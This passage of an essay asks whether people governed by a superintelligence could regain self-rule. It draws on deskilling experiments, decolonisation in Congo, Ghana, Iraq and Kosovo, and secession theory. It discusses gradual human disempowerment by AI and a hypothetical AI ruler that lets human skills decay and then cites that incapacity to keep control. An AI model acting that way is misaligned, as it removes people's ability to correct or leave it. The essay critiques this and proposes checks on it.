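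People governed by AI could have lost three things they would need to govern themselves. The first is individual skill, such as a surgeon's ability to operate. The second is institutions and records, including land registers, case law, rules of procedure and officials who know how to work together. A group could have a hundred good judges and still lack a court system. The third is the habit of making public decisions by arguing about a law, voting on it and obeying the result even after losing. Experiments on AI use have tested only individual skill.

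### Experiments on individual skill

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" for losing a skill, as a surgeon may when she stops operating, and "never-skilling" for not acquiring it, as when a student never operates.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced such a program and some in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average,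 so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming.

There are good reasons to doubt that the loss of skill was real. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) notes that the patients differed between the two periods. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill.

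A newer trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
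|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but this remaining gain almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Three of those seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

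Learning something new with AI has produced clearer losses, though not always. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the work. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill that anyone supervising an AI would need.

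How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent in the three where people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, and from 24 to 39 per cent in the three where they mostly let the AI write or repair it. But people chose their own approach, so the more able or curious may have chosen the approaches with higher scores.

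*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three randomized trials with 1,222 people. In the largest, people practised fractions with or without an AI assistant and then solved three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the problems, while the others solved 77 per cent. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had asked mainly for answers. They solved 65 per cent and skipped more problems. People who had asked for hints did about as well as those without AI.

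AI can also improve learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an experiment in which 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing. Students who could use AI while studying scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test they took without it, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 13 randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. Learning losses often came where AI could do the practice for the learner.

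This suggests that using AI doesn't inevitably make people less able. People seem to keep or gain skill when they still do the hard part themselves. But under the AI-run order, most people would have no reason to do any part of a surgeon's or judge's work.

### From single tasks to governing

The experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few years, and the Polish and Norwegian doctors went on performing colonoscopies throughout. After fifty years of AI government, the region might have no one who had ever performed a colonoscopy. The experiments could therefore greatly understate the problem.

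They also tested tasks with right answers. A minister choosing whether to fund a flood wall or a hospital has no correct answer to check against, and has to justify the choice to people who disagree. The effects of AI on one kind of task may not carry over to another, even within medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that AI helped doctors detect cancers and adenomas, but that access to GPT-4 raised their scores on open-ended diagnosis only from 74 to 76 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

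The loss would be hard to measure for a whole population, even in a well-designed study. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling by comparing the decisions people make alone after repeatedly using an algorithm with the decisions they would have made if they had never used it. Estimating the latter for the million would require a similar region that had never used AI.

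A fixed standard requires only that judges be good enough, and they might be even if they were somewhat worse than the judges of their grandparents' time. A drop from 77 to 71 per cent would rarely determine whether a region could govern itself, but having nobody who had trained as a judge would.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how a society could reach that point without anyone planning it. They argue that states serve their people partly because they need them. A government that depends on taxes needs productive citizens, so it builds schools. One that depends on soldiers and officials can't mistreat people too badly, because the soldiers and officials may refuse its orders. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

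If AI systems do the work, generate the profits that fund the state, and staff the police, this pressure weakens. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what existing law means. Citizens would find it harder to understand the government and have less to withhold from it. Kulveit and colleagues think that losses of human influence over the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them.

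We have assumed that the superintelligence is benevolent and looks after people although it doesn't need them, but people could still lose the ability to govern. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying for training once they expect machines to take over a job. This leaves fewer capable people, which makes the machines more necessary. Few twenty-year-olds in the region would spend ten years learning surgery if every patient preferred the superintelligence, so surgical training could end even if nobody closed the medical school.

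Institutions could decay in the same way. A superintelligence might keep land records in a form that only another AI can search, or write a tax code with a separate rule for every household. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may become unable to navigate the law without AI. The million would then have to replace many of their laws with simpler ones that human judges could apply.

This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and a similar scenario for combining a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is questionable as a forecast, but the million's case doesn't depend on it, because it begins with a superintelligence already in charge.

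### The Congo and the Gold Coast

The Belgian Congo is an example of a ruler training few successors and then leaving quickly. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, colonial schooling aimed only to produce "auxiliary forces", while Belgians kept the key posts. After the Second World War, Belgian planners expected decolonisation in 1985. Riots broke out in January 1959, and a year later a conference in Brussels set independence for 30 June 1960, about four months away.

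About 3,000 Congolese had attended Catholic seminaries by independence, according to Weiss (2012) in *The Congo's Independence Struggle Viewed Fifty Years Later*. The education there was rigorous, and several of these men became political leaders, including the first president, Joseph Kasavubu. Weiss therefore thinks the often-repeated figure of just sixteen university graduates, in a country of about 15 million, gives a very false impression. There were only a handful of secular graduates, and no Congolese doctors, lawyers or engineers, but Weiss thinks the biggest problem was inexperience, because the Belgians had let the Congolese hold only low positions in the administration.

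The Belgians had not promoted any Congolese soldiers to officer rank either, and four days after independence practically the whole army mutinied. Nearly all the Belgian civil servants then fled, leaving ministries that nobody knew how to run. A week after the mutiny, the mineral-rich province of Katanga declared its own independence with Belgian support. The United Nations sent a large peacekeeping force. Rebels later captured half the country, and it was reunited only under the dictatorship of Joseph-Désiré Mobutu.

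Lack of preparation did not cause all of this. Weiss thinks that even with better preparation, Belgian interests would have backed Katanga's secession and Cold War powers would have interfered. As in Timor-Leste and South Sudan, it is hard to separate the effects of inexperience from those of violence. But Weiss suspects a few more years of rapid promotion in the army and administration would have left the Congolese far better off.

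Britain prepared the Gold Coast, now Ghana, more thoroughly. A university college opened there in 1948. In 1951 voters elected an assembly, and Kwame Nkrumah's party began to run much of the government while a British governor kept reserve powers. Two more general elections followed before independence in 1957. By then Ghana's ministers had spent six years in office, and its voters had seen parties win and lose. Some British officials and army officers stayed on. The new state kept working, and in 1960 it sent troops to the United Nations force in the Congo.

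Preparation did not keep Ghana democratic. Nkrumah made it a one-party state in 1964, and the army and police overthrew him two years later. Ghana was also much smaller than the Congo and had no province like Katanga, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from training. Still, the Congo had educated people but lacked experienced ones. If the superintelligence gave several thousand of the million an excellent education in law and administration, they might still be as inexperienced as the former seminarians. They would also need years of practice in governing while someone could still correct their mistakes.

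### When a handover stops being possible

Suppose the region has 2,000 doctors when the superintelligence takes over its hospitals. Their ages are spread evenly from 25 to 65, and they go on practising until they retire at 65. If nobody new trains, 50 retire every year, and the number left after *t* years is

2,000 × (40 − *t*) / 40

Half are gone after 20 years and all of them after 40.

Now suppose that training a doctor takes ten years and that only working doctors can teach. In year 30 the youngest doctor is 55 and will retire just as a class starting that year qualifies. Any later class would lose its last teacher before it finished. Year 30 is therefore the practical deadline for a handover without outside teachers, even though the region still has 500 doctors then.

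The delay becomes very long even before that point. Suppose each doctor can teach one student at a time, a new class starts every ten years, and the region needs 1,000 doctors.

| Year training restarts | Doctors at that point | Doctors still working ten years later | Year the region has a lasting supply of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 1,000 | No shortage |
| 20 | 1,000 | 500 | 40 |
| 25 | 750 | 250 | 55 |
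| 29 | 550 | 50 | 89 |
| 30 | 500 | 0 | Never |

Restarting in year 25 instead of year 20 adds fifteen years to the recovery. Waiting four more years adds another 34, because the region then has to rebuild a profession from 50 teachers.

Real deadlines would be less exact. Retired doctors can teach, and advanced students can help beginners. But doctors who stopped practising when the superintelligence took over might be poor teachers long before they reached 65. The same calculation applies to judges, engineers and tax inspectors, and a state needs all of them at once.

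People who have outside teachers don't have to learn by a deadline. The Congo had no doctors of its own in 1960, but the World Health Organization sent foreign ones and helped Congolese medical assistants finish their training in France. If no other human-run country existed, the million's only outside teacher would be the superintelligence. It would probably teach very well if it made students do the work themselves. People who want to live without advanced AI might dislike learning from it, but they could accept it for ten or twenty years so that they could do without it afterwards.

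It is less clear that AI could teach people the habit of making public decisions. It could explain how a parliament works, but people would have to learn to accept losing a vote by experiencing it. They would need elected councils with real powers well before independence, as the Gold Coast had.

### Leaving early, or keeping the skills alive

A group could avoid much of this by leaving before the skills disappear. While its members still had money and influence, they could use AI to build homes, power stations and clinics, and then run them themselves. A few thousand people with a shared purpose can agree on rules more easily than a whole society can. For much of history, people who disliked their rulers could move away and start again.

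Those earlier groups usually took farmers, builders and experienced leaders with them. A settlement that AI had built might depend on AI for repairs, in which case its founders would not be independent. Leaving early also helps only people who know early that they want to go, which excludes anyone born in, say, the fortieth year of AI government.

The superintelligence could instead help people keep their skills while it governed. Autopilots fly most of a typical airline journey, but pilots must be able to take over, so in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. The superintelligence could likewise let human judges hear small claims and human surgeons do routine operations while it watched, ready to step in. It could also keep paper copies of essential records and a short legal code that people could apply unaided.

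Research on learning suggests how to design such a reserve. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people used AI more when asking for help had less of a downside, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback on how people were using an AI assistant led them to hand less of their thinking over to it. Exams without AI would help identify who could do the work unaided. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that those who showed signs of relying on AI generally improved more slowly, but that this was not true of those on the rosters of two elite competitions. This is consistent with the idea that AI-free contests select people who have used AI to support their practice and screen out those who have used it as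 a substitute.

With a reserve, some patients would be operated on by a human when the superintelligence could do it better, and taxpayers would support thousands of people whose work it could do for less money. But many of the patients could be volunteers, and a rich society could easily afford the salaries. The reserve would be worth having even if nobody ever wanted to leave, because people would also need these skills if the superintelligence failed.

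### Whether a ruler may cite incapacity it helped to cause

Altman and Wellman's rule is that colonial powers may not withhold the means of self-government. By extension, this would forbid a superintelligence from closing the law schools. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a superintelligence that kept the schools open but did nothing as people stopped attending.

The superintelligence could argue that it only offered better doctors and judges, and that people chose them. It could also argue that a patient with a burst appendix will die without a surgeon, no matter who caused the shortage. The capacity condition exists to protect that patient, who may have voted to stay, and the danger to them is a strong reason not to secede next month.

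If the million don't know how to govern themselves, that could justify delaying their secession but not refusing it forever. Suppose a doctor has prescribed a sedative for so many years that stopping suddenly could cause seizures. The doctor should help the patient reduce the dose safely until she can stop, even if the original prescription was sensible. The superintelligence would likewise owe the million training and a gradual handover, whether or not it did anything wrong by governing them so well.

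A superintelligence's position is weaker if it foresaw the decay and could easily have prevented it, and it could hardly claim not to have foreseen it. It also couldn't rely much on people's consent, because the people who stopped training as judges may have been the grandparents of those who now want to leave. The grandparents' convenience is a poor reason to deny their grandchildren self-government. In Wellman's comparison with a parent, the superintelligence would be like a parent who cites a grown daughter's helplessness after never letting her do anything for herself.

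In December 1960, while the Congo was in crisis, the United Nations General Assembly declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". At the time, Weiss would have condemned talk of delay as support for imperialism, but now suspects that a negotiated transition would have served the Congolese better.

These views are compatible if "pretext" means a delay that the ruler doesn't use to prepare anyone. If the superintelligence tells the million in year 20 that they have too few doctors, and then trains nobody, the same objection will be stronger in year 25 and decisive in year 30. The superintelligence would gain a permanent claim to the region by doing nothing. It may therefore cite the shortage to postpone the handover only while it is working to end the shortage.

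The million would have obligations too. If the superintelligence offered 1,000 free places at a medical school and only 200 people enrolled, it would no longer be mainly responsible for the shortage of doctors. Wellman requires a group to be willing as well as able to run a state, and people who vote for hospitals staffed by humans but won't train to work in them have not shown that they are willing.

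## Who should judge whether a group is ready

If a ruler may postpone a handover only until people are prepared to govern, someone has to decide when they are prepared. In the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, international bodies made such decisions about mandated territories, colonies and Kosovo. These cases did not involve AI, but the million would face the same difficulty, because a territory's ruler usually knows the most about it.

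### The League of Nations and Iraq

After the First World War, the victors took over Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire and governed them as "mandates" on behalf of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* describes the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world and places them under the "tutelage" of advanced nations. Some former Ottoman territories were to receive a foreign power's advice only until they could "stand alone". The article does not define that ability, name anyone to judge it or set a date.

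The League's Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel that examined the ruling powers' annual reports, agreed on general tests of readiness only in 1931, when Britain wanted to end its mandate over Iraq. The legal scholar Norman Bentwich describes the members' reasoning in *The Termination of the A Mandates* (1933). Van Rees held that the League could end a mandate only if the ruling power asked it to. Lord Lugard, a former colonial governor, thought that only the ruling power could judge whether a new state was ready.

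The Commission chose five tests and applied them to Iraq that November. Its reasons for deciding that Iraq had passed are in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931).

| Test | Why the Commission passed Iraq |
|---|---|
| A settled government that can keep essential services running | Britain said that Iraq had one, and the Commission had no information to the contrary |
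| The ability to defend its territory and independence | Iraq's own forces could not do this, but League membership and an alliance with Britain would make up for it |
| The ability to keep the peace throughout the territory | Britain said that the army and police could cope with anything foreseeable |
| Enough money for a government's normal needs | Iraq's finances looked sound, although its new currency was not yet in circulation |
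| Laws and courts that give equal justice to all | Iraq had them, subject to some improvements and to guarantees like those in a recent agreement with Britain |

The Commission admitted that it had never directly observed Iraq's government. It relied on Britain's reports, answers from British representatives, and petitions that arrived with Britain's comments attached. It also said it would not have considered ending the mandate if Britain had not accepted moral responsibility should Iraq prove unworthy of the League's confidence.

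Some of Britain's evidence was impressive. According to Bentwich, the number of senior British officials in Iraq fell from 364 in 1920 to 118 in 1931, and 46 people had served as ministers. In 1930 the British High Commissioner commented on only 9 per cent of the Iraqi ministers' 450 resolutions. But Britain had promised in 1929, two years before the tests existed, to support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932. Britain would no longer have to govern Iraq but would keep its air bases there under a 25-year treaty.

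Iraq joined the League in October 1932, which ended the mandate. As a condition of joining, it had promised to protect its minorities. The Assyrians, a Christian minority, had been so afraid that they asked the League to help them emigrate or let them settle in Syria. Ten months after independence, Iraqi soldiers killed hundreds of them in and around the village of Simele. An army general overthrew the government in 1936, and Britain invaded in 1941 after another coup.

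This record shows that the tests measured the wrong thing. Four of the five measured the government's capabilities, and an army that can keep the peace can also massacre a minority. Britain's moral responsibility didn't help the Assyrians, because nobody could enforce it. The record doesn't show that Iraq should have stayed under British rule, which had been violent too.

France's mandate next door in Syria lasted much longer. The French representative told the Commission that it would be morally difficult to refuse Syria what Iraq had been given. France and Syria negotiated a treaty of independence in 1936, but the French parliament never ratified it, and French troops stayed until 1946. Syria was arguably less prepared, since it had less experience of parliament and France had divided it into several parts. Still, each mandate ended when the ruling power was willing to end it or could no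 longer keep control.

### Abolishing the test in 1960

By 1960, many former colonies belonged to the United Nations and were tired of arguments about preparedness. In December the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, which ruled out inadequate preparation as a pretext for delaying independence and called for "immediate steps" to transfer all powers to the colonies without conditions. The vote was 89 to 0, with nine countries abstaining, including the colonial powers Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and Spain.

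In the debate, Britain argued that each territory needed its own timetable and pointed out that 29 of those it governed had fewer than a million people. The Soviet Union wanted every colony to be independent by the end of 1961, but the Assembly rejected that deadline.

The resolution made independence depend on what people wanted rather than on whether they were ready. UN membership rose from 99 states in 1960 to 154 in 1980, mostly through the admission of former colonies, and the new states fared very differently. Botswana would have failed almost any test of readiness. When it became independent in 1966, it had 22 university graduates and 12 kilometres of paved road, according to the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. Yet it has held regular elections ever since, and for decades its economy grew faster than almost any other.

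The million could not rely on the resolution, because the Assembly was dealing with colonies and condemned, in the same text, attempts to break up the territory of an existing country. The million's region is part of the AI-run order's territory, so a superintelligence could quote the resolution against them. The argument for distrusting rulers who claim their subjects are unprepared extends more easily to the million than the legal right does.

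### Kosovo's 109 goals

Kosovo had been a province of Serbia. After NATO's war against Yugoslavia in 1999, a United Nations mission known as UNMIK governed its nearly two million people, most of them ethnic Albanians who wanted independence. From 2002 the mission's policy was "standards before status", meaning that talks about independence had to wait until Kosovo met standards in eight fields, including democratic institutions, the rule of law and the return of refugees. According to UNMIK's *Standards make Kosovo a home for all*, officials divided these fields into 109 goals, which they presented to the Security Council in December 2003. The month before, the United States had announced that Kosovo's progress would be reviewed in mid-2005 and that talks could begin if it passed.

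In March 2004, Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo. Nineteen people died and about 4,000 fled their homes. That November, the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, forwarded a review by the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide (*Letter dated 17 November 2004 from the Secretary-General*). Eide had concluded that the UN's policy of "standards before status" lacked credibility because people thought the standards were unachievable. Unemployment was 60 to 70 per cent, and Albanian leaders saw the policy as a way to delay the question of independence. Eide advised the UN to concentrate on a few urgent and achievable priorities, hand over more powers, and start preparing soon for talks on Kosovo's status, since he thought there would never be a good moment for them.

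The mission also assessed its own work. Its head, Søren Jessen-Petersen, wrote the assessment that the United Nations published in May (United Nations, 2005), and he found that progress was continuing. After Eide carried out a second review that year, the Security Council endorsed the start of talks (Congressional Research Service, 2006), even though Kosovo had still not met all the standards. The talks produced no agreement, and Kosovo declared independence in 2008. More than a hundred countries have recognised it, but Serbia has not.

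Nobody ever passed or failed Kosovo on the original terms. The 109 goals were more precise than the League's five tests, but that didn't help much when nobody knew what would happen if Kosovo met 80 of them. One of the eight fields was dialogue with Serbia, which Serbia could delay by refusing to talk. The UN also set a bad example by waiting until people had rioted to drop its requirement that Kosovo meet all the standards before talks could start.

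### The two possible mistakes

A judge can let a group go too early or hold it back too long. If the million people seceded and their new government turned out as weak as Nigeria's, more than 1,100 additional young children could die each year. Holding them back would keep them under a government they reject, and their skills could decay while they waited.

A judge who fears blame will tend to tell a group to wait, because wrongly approving secession is much easier to see than wrongly refusing it. Everyone would know if children started dying in the new state, but nobody can observe how well a refused region would have governed itself.

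How certain a judge should be depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *q* be the probability that the group is ready, *R* the cost of releasing it if it is unready, and *H* the cost of holding it if it is ready. Releasing it is better when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*R*, which is the same as

*q* > *R* / (*R* + *H*)

If releasing an unready group is as bad as holding back a ready one, the judge should let the group go once it is more likely than not to be ready. If releasing an unready group is four times as bad, the judge should wait until the probability reaches 80 per cent. Two people who both accept a forecast of 70 per cent can therefore disagree about whether to let the group go. The superintelligence may give the best estimate of *q*, the probability that the group is ready, but being good at forecasting doesn't entitle it to decide how much self-government is worth compared with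 safety.

### Four possible judges

If the million judged their own readiness, they would probably leave too early, because their leaders would gain office by leaving and the voters may never have seen a human run a hospital. Much of the harm would fall on the 280,000 adults in the earlier example who voted to stay and on the 300,000 people who had no vote. A capacity condition would hardly constrain a majority that could declare that it had met the condition. But the million know better than outsiders how much hardship they are willing to put up with.

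The superintelligence would be more likely to hold on too long, because concern for people's safety may lead it to give their deaths much more weight than their wish for independence. Its forecast would also depend on its own plans, since the number of patients who die after independence depends partly on whether it trains surgeons, sells medicine and keeps the border open. If it wrongly kept the million people in, no evidence of the mistake would ever appear. Courts disqualify a judge who has a stake in a case, even if she is honest, because nobody else can tell whether her interest affected the verdict.

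Ignoring the superintelligence's forecasts would still be foolish. It could publish forecasts that people can check, such as how many trainee judges will pass their exams this year and how many patients human surgeons will lose. It should also forecast separately what would happen with and without its help. A good record on one-year forecasts would give people some reason to trust its ten-year ones, although a forecast about a society that has never existed would still be harder to check.

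An independent human panel has no territory to lose, but the Mandates Commission shows how easily a panel comes to depend on the ruler for its facts. Bentwich called its report on Iraq a study in "the gentle art of passing responsibility". A panel like that makes whichever mistake the ruler prefers. In Iraq, where the ruler wanted to leave, the Assyrians suffered for it. If the ruler wanted to stay, the group would face a long and pointless wait. A panel for the million would need its own inspectors and statisticians, and members chosen by both sides. Finding neutral members could be hard if everyone outside the region lived under the superintelligence.

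A trial period of self-rule replaces much of the forecasting with evidence, though that evidence can mislead in either direction. A region may look more capable than it is because the superintelligence quietly prevents every disaster, or less capable because a new government's first years are its worst. A failed trial would still harm people, but for less time than a failed independent state would. In the earlier calculation, releasing an unready group did four times as much harm as holding a ready one, so release required an 80 per cent probability of readiness. If a trial made the two harms equal, the required probability would fall to 50 per cent.

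### The burden of proof

Some cases will be doubtful even with good evidence, and one side will have to lose. Wellman presumes in favour of self-determination. Extended to the million, his presumption suggests that anyone who wants to stop them must give a good reason. Buchanan warns that permissive rules are dangerous without impartial institutions to apply them. If no such institution exists, a group that can't protect its minorities may claim that it can, and other countries will have to guess whether this is true.

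Whether the presumption protects a group depends on how capacity bears on the right to secede. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what gives a group that right from what defeats it, and notes that prominent theorists don't always keep the two apart. Capacity could be a condition of having the right, or a lack of it could defeat the right. Beran treats a group's being too small as a reason for the state to refuse, so presumably the state should have to prove it. Wellman makes being able to govern part of what gives a group the right, so on his theory the million could be asked to prove their capacity before the presumption protects them.

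Other institutions assign the burden of proof by asking which mistake is worse and who has the evidence. Criminal courts make the prosecution prove guilt because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than acquitting a guilty one. Drug regulators make a company prove that its medicine is safe because a dangerous one could harm thousands of people and the company has the data. The million resemble the drug company in that their failure would hurt people who didn't choose the risk. But the superintelligence holds nearly all the data and controls much of what the million would need to prove they are ready.

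A fair solution would divide the burden of proof. To begin a trial, the million would have to show that they have enough trained people and a plan for each essential service, but not that they will succeed. After the trial, the superintelligence would have to show that they had failed, using measures both sides had accepted beforehand. If the results were unclear, the million would become independent. This respects Wellman's presumption and answers part of Buchanan's worry, because an institution would exist to apply the rule. A trial also resembles the waiting periods that Buchanan accepts, but people would learn something during it.

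### A trial for the million

Kosovo was given standards to meet but no date for a decision on its status. South Sudan's 2005 peace agreement promised a vote on independence after six years of self-government, however well or badly that government performed. The 2001 peace agreement for Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea, combined standards with a deadline. It required a vote on independence between ten and fifteen years after the region elected its first autonomous government. The national and Bougainville governments could consider disarmament and the quality of government when choosing the date, but they could not delay the vote past the fifteenth year. The vote took place in 2019, and about 98 per cent chose independence, although the result did not bind Papua New Guinea's parliament.

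The million's trial should also have a fixed length, and ten years seems about right. Human officials could take over the services one at a time in the first two years. The new institutions would then have three years to settle, and the group would be judged on the last five. Ten years would also allow three elections, so voters would probably have a chance to remove a government.

In a shorter trial, it would be easy to mistake bad luck for bad government. With 10,000 births a year and a true rate of 3 child deaths per 1,000, the region would have 30 deaths in an average year, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 19 to 41. Over five years, the likely range is 126 to 174 deaths, or a measured rate of about 2.5 to 3.5 per 1,000.

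The levels below are only illustrative, but both sides would have to agree on some such list before the trial began.

| Measure | Needed in years 6 to 10 | Emergency in any year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before age five | An average of at most 6.5 per 1,000 births, the US rate in 2024 | More than 25 per 1,000 births |
| Homicides | An average of at most 5.1 per 100,000 people, the world rate in 2024 | More than 25 per 100,000 people |
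| Courts | Nine in ten people held in custody get a trial within a year | Courts stop sitting for a month |
| Elections | Elections happen on time and losing governments leave office | The government cancels an election or ignores the result |
| People who voted to stay | They can campaign, hold office and cross the border for treatment | Officials attack or expel them, or let others do so |
| Independence from AI | Essential services run for one month a year without the superintelligence's help | An essential service collapses and officials can't restart it |

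The fifth row covers what the League's tests missed in Iraq. The sixth tests whether a region looks capable only because the superintelligence is always helping. The superintelligence could still step in during that month if someone's life was in danger.

The levels are lenient, which a fixed standard allows. At 6.5 deaths per 1,000 births, 65 young children would die in the region each year, compared with ten under the superintelligence in the earlier example. Anyone who finds that unacceptable could argue for a stricter level before the trial, but should then explain why the United States, which would not meet it, may govern itself.

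If the million missed a level in the last five years, they would keep their claim and get three more years to fix that service, with help if they wanted it. The trial would fail if they missed the same level again, or if an emergency lasted more than six months after the superintelligence had offered to help. The region would then return to the AI-run order and could apply for another trial after a set time, perhaps ten years. During an emergency, the superintelligence could take over the failing service for up to a year, but it should not be able to take over the rest of the government.

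A human panel would count the deaths and decide whether an emergency existed. Officials who know that child deaths will decide their future may be tempted to record newborns who die as stillbirths, so the panel's own staff would need access to hospital records. The panel would also have to disregard failures that the superintelligence had caused, for example by closing the border to patients. If the panel had not found a failure within six months of the end of the trial, authority would pass to the region automatically, so nobody could keep the million waiting by delaying a decision.

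## Who votes, on what question and by what majority

A successful trial would show that human officials can run the region, but not that the people there want them to. Under choice theories, a vote decides that. Before the vote, somebody has to decide who may take part, what to ask and how many votes are enough. Any of these decisions can change the result.

### The boundary problem

The lawyer Ivor Jennings argued in 1956 that letting the people decide sounds reasonable but is ridiculous, because "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people" (quoted in Luque 2020, *The “Who”*). This is the boundary problem. A vote can't settle who is entitled to vote in it, because people would first have to settle who could vote on that.

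In the earlier example, 420,000 of the region's 700,000 voters, or 60 per cent, want to leave. Suppose the superintelligence treats a neighbouring city as part of the region. The city has 300,000 voters, and 60,000 of them want to leave. The total in favour of leaving is then 480,000 out of a million, or 48 per cent, so the region stays although nobody has changed their mind.

Most secession votes use an existing administrative unit. Quebec, Scotland, Montenegro and Alberta all voted within borders that were decades old. Such a unit already has an electoral roll, and neither side drew its border to win the vote. But the border may enclose people who would never have chosen to be inside it. When Alberta voted in October 2026 on whether to start a process that could lead to separation, support for staying in Canada was overwhelming in First Nations communities, according to Cournoyer (2026),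 in *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*. If the province as a whole had wanted to leave, those communities could have objected to having their future decided by a border drawn in 1905.

Beran, Philpott and Waters would let the people who want to leave propose the area. This prevents the old state from choosing an area where they would lose, but a movement could still draw the border to secure its own majority. With 420,000 supporters, it could claim land that holds as many as 419,999 opponents. The risk is that it will include every hostile town it can outvote. Leaving such a town out does its residents no harm, since they keep the government they prefer. Beran's recursive votes would let opponents who were included drop out again, but only where they form a local majority.

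Luque thinks even that safeguard depends on who draws the boundary. If Catalonia voted by 51 to 49 per cent to leave Spain, with opponents spread evenly across it, the opponents couldn't hold a vote of their own, because they wouldn't form a majority in any one place. But they would be scattered only within the area that the secessionists chose. In Spain as a whole, they would belong to a large, continuous territory where most people want to stay together.

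Philpott would answer that other Spaniards have no say, since one person's autonomy doesn't include the power to restrict someone else's. Luque replies that this assumes Catalans and Spaniards are already two separate groups, which is the point in dispute. Copp identifies a society by its social network, the people among whom its members find friends, spouses and colleagues. Luque finds this test too vague to distinguish Catalonia from Spain. It would be no clearer for the million, who may have friends and relatives all over the AI-run order.

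A third proposal gives a vote to everyone whose interests the decision affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin, who defends this principle, accepts that it would let virtually everyone vote on virtually everything. Buchanan thinks Copp's principle of equal respect would similarly lead to a worldwide referendum on every border.

### Whether those who stay behind should vote

A more modest version would extend the vote only to the rest of the existing state. Spain's government holds that all Spaniards must decide on Catalan independence, while Beaulac, in *Sovereignty referendums*, calls the idea of a countrywide vote on Quebec "borderline absurd". Luque gives the best argument for including everyone in the state, which is that secession takes away people's influence over matters that will still affect them, such as welfare spending and territorial waters. If the richest neighbourhood in Barcelona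 voted to leave the city, it would seem unfair to give the other residents no say.

A small region could never win a vote of the whole AI-run order on its own. If the order has 35 million voters, the region's 700,000 are 2 per cent of them. Even if they all wanted to leave, they would need nearly 17 million votes from elsewhere, so the region could secede only with other voters' permission.

Luque concludes that no democratic principle can determine which group may secede, so a majority for leaving doesn't create a unilateral right. It does oblige the state to address people's reasons for wanting to leave. But Luque accepts that the same argument counts against the borders of existing states, which weren't drawn democratically either. The argument is therefore a weak reason for keeping the million in, because if neither border has a democratic basis, the superintelligence's border doesn't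 take precedence simply because it came first.

The people who stay have a claim to be heard about particular losses. If the departing region contains data centres or human overseers that the remaining order needs, those who stay could vote on the terms of the handover. Giving them a veto over the secession itself would be disproportionate, because they would be nearly as well governed afterwards as before.

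The region's existing border therefore seems the best starting point for deciding who votes, as long as the superintelligence didn't redraw it after people began talking about leaving. Towns near the border could then vote separately, as they did in the Jura.

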